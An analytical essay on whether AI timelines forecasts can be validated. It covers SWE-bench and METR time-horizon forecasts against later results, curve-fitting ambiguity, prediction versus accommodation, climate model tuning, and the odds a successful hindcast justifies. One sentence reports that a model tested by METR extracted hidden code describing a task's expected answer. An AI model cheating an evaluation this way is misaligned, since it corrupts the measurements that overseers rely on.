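Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best AI systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026, though a summary in the same paper says 85%. The AI Futures Project reports that the best score at the end of 2025 was 81%, so the 87% forecast was about six points too high. That error is smaller than the method's typical error in the earlier test, even though the forecast looked much further ahead. The forecast was also closer than a survey of forecasters, who had expected 88%.

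The result looks even better next to a crude forecast of no improvement. When the paper came out, the best published result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, was 62%. A forecast that this would remain the record would have missed by 19 points.

Surprisingly, the forecast was too high. The paper had warned that it might be too low because it made no allowance for models that reason at length before answering, and such models did arrive. The forecast may have been too high because the method assumes scores can rise to 100%, which would be wrong if some of the tasks are faulty.

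This is only one result. Scores on SWE-bench Verified depend heavily on the software that lets a model run commands and edit files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% instead of 62% when it used the researchers' own simple software. The 87% forecast combined scores from many different setups, which the test on past data had not done. The paper also gives a forecast of 54% for models using the simple software, but checking it would require running newer models with that software.

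The same method gave a much less precise forecast for RE-Bench, where the researchers had scores for only eight models. They expected AI to match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033.

### METR's trend after March 2025

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of seven months since 2019 and about 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025 alone, but the shorter estimate relied on few models. Both estimates were public in March 2025, before later models came out, so those models' results are an out-of-sample test.

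The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute horizon in February 2025 and extends it at each rate. All horizons are for a 50% success rate.

| AI model | Months later | Seven-month doubling | 3.5-month doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 1.4 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.0 hours | 5.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.5 | 2.6 hours | 8.1 hours | 12 hours |
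| GPT-6 Astra | Up to 21 | Up to 6.7 hours | Up to 53 hours | About a working week |

The last row comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the update's main results, including a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR changed its tasks and calculations during this period, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable.

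Forecasts based on the seven-month rate were too low for every model in the table, and the gap had reached a factor of about six by late 2026. The 3.5-month rate gave very accurate forecasts. Even so, forecasters in March 2025 had good reasons to prefer the longer record. Kwa and colleagues' data couldn't show whether the recent speed-up would last.

The speed-up became clearer over the following months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year.

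People who followed the trend closely were still surprised. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made that January for the longest horizon at the end of the year. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low. November's result of a working week, or about 40 hours, was near the top of her range.

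### Four curves with the same past

A steady doubling time is only one way to extend METR's data. In 2025 titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the eleven models METR had measured by then. The curves fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other reached a horizon of only a few months.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* did this more thoroughly with METR's revised data. It fitted a statistical model that estimates each AI system's ability and each task's difficulty together, then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. One gave steady exponential growth, two could accelerate, and one levelled off. All four fitted about equally well. The table shows when each would reach a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% ranges in brackets. The 125-year horizon is linked to the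 AI Futures Project's milestone of fully automated coding.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
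| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The choice between the steady and quadratic curves moves the later date by about two and a half years. New data may not show which curve is right soon, because AI reaching a one-month horizon in the summer of 2028 would fall within both curves' ranges.

A METR researcher replied that the analysis had left out models from before the revised data began, and that the full record since 2019 would probably favour steady growth or a slight acceleration. The post's author then added the older models. The four curves still fitted about equally well, but the full record had a visible bend that no single smooth curve captured easily. The choice of start date also caused trouble with the *AI 2027* graph. Recent growth looks like a speed-up when the early models are included and normal when they are left out.

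The post also argued that METR overstates horizons at 80% reliability roughly tenfold, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. METR's staff disagreed, and a statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that gave horizons about twice as long as METR's. The author accepted part of the criticism. Even if the original claim were correct, it would move the forecasts by only a year or two, because it changes the trend's level and not its growth rate.

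### How the choice of tasks affects the trend

*How to game the METR plot* points out that the best AI systems of 2025 had horizons of between one and four hours, and that METR had only 14 tasks of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours and none of the six that take two to four hours, which came mostly from cybersecurity contests. Many of METR's tasks involve cybersecurity or machine learning, areas where AI companies were trying hard to improve their models, so horizons may have grown more slowly on other kinds of work.

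The post also suspected that METR's way of fitting curves would produce exponential growth almost regardless of the data. A METR researcher tried a different curve and got the same trend. The researcher said this was because average scores have risen fairly steadily, while METR's tasks are spaced so that each step up in score multiplies the task length. Judging by scores alone, Opus 4.5 might seem a modest improvement on OpenAI's o3, with 75% overall against 66%, but its horizon was about three times as long, according to another reply.

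METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in either direction. Opus 4.6's time horizon falls from 12 hours to just over seven on METR's private tasks alone. Most of the difference comes from a few public RE-Bench tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

The fitting method can also give strange results. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to nine. This is because a few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which stretches it towards longer tasks.

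Most of these problems affect the length of the horizon more than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people take to complete tasks. These errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but they never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

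Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the time-horizon scale is uneven. In results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth before 2025 may reflect this easier range. The range can't explain the later growth, because o1 had reached a time horizon of 39 minutes by the end of 2024.

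Recent horizons are also harder to measure. METR (2026) acknowledged that its revised set had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do, and the 95% range for Opus 4.6's horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. A forecaster scoring a prediction against METR's trend should therefore specify the task set and how to count cheating.

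### What each test could have caught

The backcast revealed that a formula gave absurd values for the past, but it couldn't show whether AI progress will accelerate, because steady and accelerating curves can both fit the same history.

The test by Pimpale and colleagues could distinguish a method that typically misses by 20 points from one that misses by eight, over periods of a few months. It couldn't show how well either would work a year ahead or after a major change in how companies train AI. Their forecast for January 2026 is better evidence on both points, although a benchmark score already at 62% leaves little room for a very large error in one direction.

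METR's trend had the hardest test, because it was published before anyone knew the later results. A plateau in 2025 would have counted against exponential growth, and the results showed that growth was faster than the predicted doubling every seven months. But the test provides little evidence about what a given horizon means in practice. Faisal reports that models which could finish week-long tasks still did worse than people on work that required judgement. To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon is enough, and Lifland's threshold was 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that difference moves the date by nearly two years.

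## Deciding how much a hindcast should count

A model's fit to past data seems to count for less if the modeller used those data to build the model. Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it does. Their arguments suggest a way to calculate how much a successful hindcast should count, and the result depends heavily on how many versions of the model the modeller could choose from.

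### Prediction and accommodation

A theory accommodates data if somebody designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. The order of events doesn't settle which is which, as Dellsén (2025) explains in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*. Astronomers knew about the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein developed general relativity, but he seems not to have used it to build the theory, so the theory predicted the drift. John Worrall also denies in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that timing matters in itself. A hindcast can therefore count as a prediction even though the outcome is already known, as long as the outcome played no part in building the model.

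Some philosophers have doubted that prediction deserves special credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a dispute between William Whewell, who thought a theory couldn't predict a surprising result by chance, and John Stuart Mill, who thought such successes impressed only "the ignorant vulgar". In 1921 John Maynard Keynes offered an explanation for the disagreement. He argued that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have other reasons for believing it, and that those reasons strengthen the case for the theory. If the theory was only a guess, he thought, proposing it before seeing the data added nothing to that case.

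Many philosophers now hold that a successful prediction is a sign of some other virtue, such as a reliable method. In Patrick Maher's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and says the 100th will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. We would trust the second person much more about the last toss, because 99 correct guesses are very unlikely to be luck. Marc Lange changed the example so that the tosses alternated between tails and heads. In that version, it hardly matters whether someone wrote the sequence down in advance, because anyone can see the pattern.

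A forecast that extends a long, steady trend in training compute deserves nearly as much trust when it is made after the event as before it. Picking language modelling over games and robotics deserves much less trust in hindsight, because beforehand that choice would have been closer to a guess.

### What happens when the data set the parameters

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a fault only when the modeller fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting the random noise in the data as well as the pattern. In their example, Penny builds a theory from part of a dataset and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before building hers. If we can examine both theories, we can compare them directly, for instance with a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

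score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version) − number of adjustable parameters

In that case it doesn't matter who predicted what. But if we can't see how the theories were built, Penny's success is a reason to think she didn't overfit.

Most AI modellers are in Annie's position, and Akaike's score doesn't help them much because it counts only parameters fitted to data, while many inputs to timelines models come from judgement. Someone who tries ten values for spending growth and keeps one has adjusted a parameter, even if the published code shows a single fixed number.

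Worrall is stricter about data used to set a parameter. Such data can support one version of a theory over its other versions, but not the general theory. For example, physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the pattern it makes after passing through two slits. If light is a wave, the pattern is good evidence for that wavelength, but using it this way gives no extra reason to think that light is a wave. Similarly, the Epoch growth figures used to refit Davidson's takeoff model are evidence for the new settings if Davidson's equations are right, but not for the equations themselves.

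Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, give a small example in which Worrall's rule works. Two equations each have three adjustable numbers:

z = ax + by + c

z = dx + ey² + f

Three observations are enough to set the numbers in each equation, and both equations then fit those observations perfectly. For a fourth observation, with x = 3 and y = 4, the equation without the square gives 10 and the one with the square gives about 11.1. The observed value is 10, which matches only the equation without the square. A timelines model usually has several adjustable inputs and a single arrival date to match. Once the modeller has used that date to set the inputs, no observation is left to test the model against.

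The rule doesn't hold in general, however. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that the same data can properly set a model's parameters and also count for or against the model as a whole. They treat a general model as a collection of versions and average over them:

P(data | model) = sum of P(data | version) × P(version | model)

Suppose two models each have four equally plausible versions. Three versions of the first model match the past, but only one version of the second does. The data then favour the first model by 3 to 1, even though the best versions of both fit equally well.

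This average is useful for hindcasts because it gives a flexible model little credit for having one good version. In the invented 2016 example, 13 of the 81 combinations of inputs, or 16%, gave a date within two years of 2030. If the milestone had arrived in 2030, an unskilled model like the one described earlier would have come that close 13% of the time, so the evidence would favour the timelines model by only 1.2 to 1, however accurate its best version was.

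### How climate scientists handle it

Climate models can't calculate everything directly, so modellers adjust the parameters for processes such as clouds until the results look reasonable. This is called tuning, and the people who do it already know how much the world warmed during the twentieth century.

*Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) describes deliberately tuning a climate model to match past warming. After the modeling group corrected some programming errors, doubling the carbon dioxide in the model eventually warmed it by about 7°C, roughly twice as much as before. The earlier version had already warmed too much over the twentieth century, so the group changed how the model represented clouds, among other things, until doubling carbon dioxide warmed it by only about 3°C. The finished model matches past warming very well, but the match isn't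 independent evidence that the model is right.

Mauritsen and Roeckner call a reasonable match with the past a "necessary, but insufficient test". A climate model can reproduce past warming with high sensitivity to carbon dioxide and strong cooling from aerosols (small particles in the air), or with lower sensitivity and weak cooling. Forecasts from these two kinds of model may differ, because carbon dioxide is expected to matter more in future and aerosols less. In a timelines model, a high compute requirement and fast spending growth can offset each other in a similar way.

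Climate modellers don't all tune to past warming. Mauritsen and Roeckner cite a survey of 23 modelling centres in which 35% called twentieth-century warming an important target and 30% said they wouldn't consider it at all. The climate science blog RealClimate points out that in one generation of models, warming trends for the century ranged from 0.25 to 1.17°C, too wide a range for precise tuning. This is a good defence of the models as a group, but it doesn't show that any particular model is free of tuning. Mauritsen and Roeckner recommend that every centre document how far the historical record influenced its decisions.

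Old projections avoid the problem because they predate the warming they describe. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 with the temperatures that followed. They scored each projection on its warming and on its warming per unit of forcing. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. They included the second score because climate modellers can't be expected to foresee how much people will emit.

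Of the 17 projections, 10 were consistent with observations as published and 14 were consistent after the correction. The average skill score was 0.69 both before and after the correction, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. Part of the rise in consistent projections may therefore come from the wider error ranges on the corrected measure.

The two scores are most informative when they differ. James Hansen's middle scenario from 1988 projected about 54% too much warming, largely because it overestimated future forcing, and correcting the forcing raised its skill score from 0.48 to 0.79. The same correction lowered the score of a 1970 projection by J. M. Mitchell from 0.91 to 0.41. Mitchell's projection left out gases other than carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low, but it also assumed that the atmosphere would respond to forcing immediately,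 which made the warming too high. These errors offset each other, so the published projection looked excellent.

RealClimate (2019) concluded that the success of past climate models should increase confidence that current ones are right for mostly the right reasons. That seems fair for a set of published projections covering several decades, but timelines models don't have a comparable record yet.

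AI forecasters could still report both scores, but the published forecast should usually count for more than it does in climate science. Governments have some control over emissions, so they can ask how much warming a given level of emissions would cause. Someone who asks when transformative AI will arrive needs the model to get spending and algorithmic progress right as well. The corrected score also requires a measured response, which climate scientists have in yearly temperature records. Nobody can measure how far an AI system is from being transformative, so the nearest substitute is probably to check whether a capability score rose with effective compute as the model predicted.

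### The odds from one hit

To work out how much a hit is worth, suppose a skilled model lands within two years of the truth half the time. The unskilled model from the earlier example does so 13% of the time. If the modeller fixed every setting in advance and ran the model once, a hit favours skill by

0.50 / 0.132 ≈ 3.8 to 1

A reader multiplies their previous odds that the model is skilled by this number. Someone who started at 50% should now be 79% confident, and someone who started at 20% should be about 49% confident.

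If the modeller ran 20 independent variants and reported the best, the relevant question is how often at least one would hit. For the skilled model the chance is 1 − 0.5²⁰, or almost exactly 100%. For the unskilled model it is 94%. The odds are then

1.00 / 0.94 ≈ 1.06 to 1

This would move the reader who started at 50% to just under 52%.

The table also shows results for variants that have a correlation of 0.9 and errors that follow a bell curve. The standard deviation is about three years for the skilled model and 12 for the unskilled one.

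| Result | Chance if skilled | Chance if unskilled | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed run hits | 50% | 13% | 3.8 to 1 for skill |
| One fixed run misses | 50% | 87% | 1.7 to 1 against |
| Best of 20 independent variants hits | Nearly 100% | 94% | 1.06 to 1 for |
| All 20 independent variants miss | About one in a million | 6% | About 60,000 to 1 against |
| Best of 20 correlated variants hits | 81% | 56% | 1.4 to 1 for |
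| All 20 correlated variants miss | 19% | 44% | 2.3 to 1 against |

The skilled model's 50% hit rate is an assumption. If the rate is 30%, one fixed hit is worth 2.3 to 1, and if it is 80%, about 6 to 1. The choice of rival matters at least as much. A rival that picks a year at random from a century would land within two years about 4% of the time, so a single hit by a model with a 50% hit rate would be worth more than 12 to 1. Modellers can therefore make a result look impressive by choosing a weak rival. Steele and Werndl describe a related problem in climate science. Nobody can list every possible model of the future, so the evidence may favour a model over the named alternative without making the model likely to be right.

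They also warn against counting old evidence twice. A detective who suspects a rich visitor because an expensive earring was found at a murder scene can't then cite the earring as a further reason for suspicion. Many people take compute-based models seriously because AI improved as training runs grew. If they already relied on that history, a hindcast that reproduces it shouldn't make them more confident again. A modeller also shouldn't multiply the odds from a 2010 hindcast by those from a 2016 one if both try to predict the same arrival date.

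Publishing all the results can reverse the conclusion. Suppose three of the 20 independent variants hit. Reporting only the best one could make the model look successful. But a skilled model should produce about ten hits and an unskilled one between two and three, so the full set of results favours the unskilled model by more than 200 to 1. The evidence favours skill only if at least six of the 20 variants hit. Correlation between the variants would make these numbers much less extreme.

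### Why a failure can mean more than a success

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. One fixed run is fairly severe, because an unskilled model fails it 87% of the time. After trying 20 independent variants and keeping the best, an unskilled model fails only 6% of the time. Passing then says very little about skill, but a model that still fails probably has little skill.

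This reasoning holds only if the modeller made choices that favoured the model. It also weakens when the variants are closely correlated, because 20 such variants don't give the model 20 separate chances. The evidence from failure then falls from 60,000:1 to 2.3:1.

A good model must also have been able to succeed with the same inputs. In the 2016 example, spending grew faster than the top of the assumed range. If that had made every variant's prediction too late, the spending range would be at fault and the equations might be fine. Rerunning the model with the actual growth figure would help distinguish bad inputs from bad equations, as the corrected scores did for Hansen's projection. The modeller should also check for coding mistakes, since one caused much of the trouble in the *AI 2027* backcast.

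Finally, the past has to be relevant to the part of the model that people care about. Steele and Werndl quote climate scientists who doubt that past data can test forecasts of a climate nobody has experienced. Takeoff models have this problem because the main effect they model, AI speeding up AI research, had barely begun before 2025. A takeoff model could pass or fail a hindcast from 2016 because of how it handles ordinary growth, whether or not it is right about automation.

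### Should people use models that nobody has validated?

Critics of AI forecasts have asked for more historical evidence than forecasters have supplied. Jacob Cannell, who had written his own brain-based forecast, complained that Cotra's report on biological anchors didn't really try to reproduce the historical evidence. A defender of the report replied that its model fits the past reasonably well, though not as well as Cannell's, and that Cannell hadn't done much to demonstrate the difference.

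One good test suggested in the exchange is to use the biological anchors method to estimate when AI should have matched people at vision or hearing. The defender found it plausible that recent progress in those fields came sooner than the method would have predicted, which would suggest that its compute requirements are too high. Cannell encouraged readers to try this but hadn't done it. The result would still depend on which part of the brain they counted, but they could compare the estimates with what actually happened.

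titotal, the physicist who ran the *AI 2027* model backwards, made a broader demand. People shouldn't base decisions on a model unless it has a strong conceptual justification or has been checked against existing data, and titotal thought this model had neither. titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast, on the grounds that it would also be shaky and would encourage overconfidence. The advice was to look for plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

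The AI Futures Project replied that full validation isn't feasible for a model that includes all the important factors. Its longer answer, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, argues that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about how soon AI will change the job market, even if they never write it down. Planning for extreme uncertainty also requires an assumption, because spreading the arrival of AGI evenly over the next thousand years would lead to very different plans from giving some weight to the short timelines of people at AI companies.

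People can't avoid the question, as the group says, but this doesn't show that its model improves on intuition. If forecasters choose the parameters by intuition, the model's output may largely reflect what they already believed. Lifland acknowledged that he had probably done this to some extent. He also said that the modelling had changed his dates and Kokotajlo's, so the output wasn't merely a restatement of their earlier opinions.

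Forecasters could test the claim that modelling beats intuition by writing down their intuitive forecasts for the next year before seeing a model's output, then comparing both with the results. There is little evidence so far, but on SWE-bench Verified, a statistical model and a survey of forecasters missed by almost the same amount. The group responds that its simulations also produce predictions about things like time horizons, which people can use to update their views before AGI arrives. Those predictions are probably the best answer to titotal, because they let people test the model without a full hindcast.

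A simpler model might also help. The one Thomas Kwa described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's newer model. Kwa accepts that complex models can be more accurate, but says they are harder to understand and more prone to overfitting. In the larger model, changing one parameter that controls whether growth in time horizons accelerates could move the predicted date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

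Kwa's model assumes that the share of AI research that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. People do the rest, and their work sets the pace:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − automated share)

Automating half the work doubles its speed, and automating 99% makes it 100 times faster. The effect on overall progress is smaller, because research also depends on computing power and gets harder over time. Kwa estimated that AI could already do 25% to 50% of the work in January 2026.

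Having fewer parameters doesn't validate the model. Kwa spent about 15 hours on it and calls the parameter values educated guesses. He would ideally test it on data from before 2026, but thinks this probably isn't feasible because there was so little automation before 2025. The model's results are similar to those of the larger model, which is mildly reassuring, but Kwa based his model on the larger one, so the two aren't independent.

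In practice, other people can explore a small model more thoroughly. Trying three values for each of 8 parameters gives 6,561 combinations, few enough to run on a computer and summarise in a paper. With 33 parameters, there are more than five million billion combinations, so the modeller would have to choose a sample, and readers would have to trust the method of choosing it.

### A procedure for running and reporting a hindcast

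1. **Register the choices.** Before the first run, publish the vantage date, the rule for admitting data, the equations, the proxies and the outcome to be scored. Say what counts as a hit and name the crude model that the hindcast has to beat. Note which choices knowledge of later events may have influenced.

2. **Get the inputs from people who haven't seen the results.** Ask a specialist in hardware prices, for instance, for the range of forecasts that people had published by 2016. The specialist will still know what happened to AI, but won't be able to adjust the range until the arrival date looks right.

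3. **Publish every variant.** Report the share that came close to the outcome, as well as the best result. Include abandoned runs, and say how similar the variants are.

4. **Give a corrected score separately.** Rerun the model with the actual values of its inputs and label the result a refit. If the original result was good and the refit is bad, look for errors that offset each other.

5. **Freeze the model and score it on new data.** Publish the code and settings, with probabilities for things that people will be able to measure within a year or two, such as the cost of the largest training run. If the modeller changes anything afterwards, the new version starts with an empty record.

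Someone other than the modeller should do the scoring. Dellsén argues that accommodated data have one advantage, in that people had less reason to manipulate them to suit the theory. Once a forecast is public, the people who made it have an interest in how the results turn out, and even honest graders have to make judgement calls.

If each hit favours skill by 3.8 to 1, three independent hits would favour it by about 54 to 1. Successive years of AI progress aren't independent, so it would take more than three years of hits from a frozen model to justify that much confidence.
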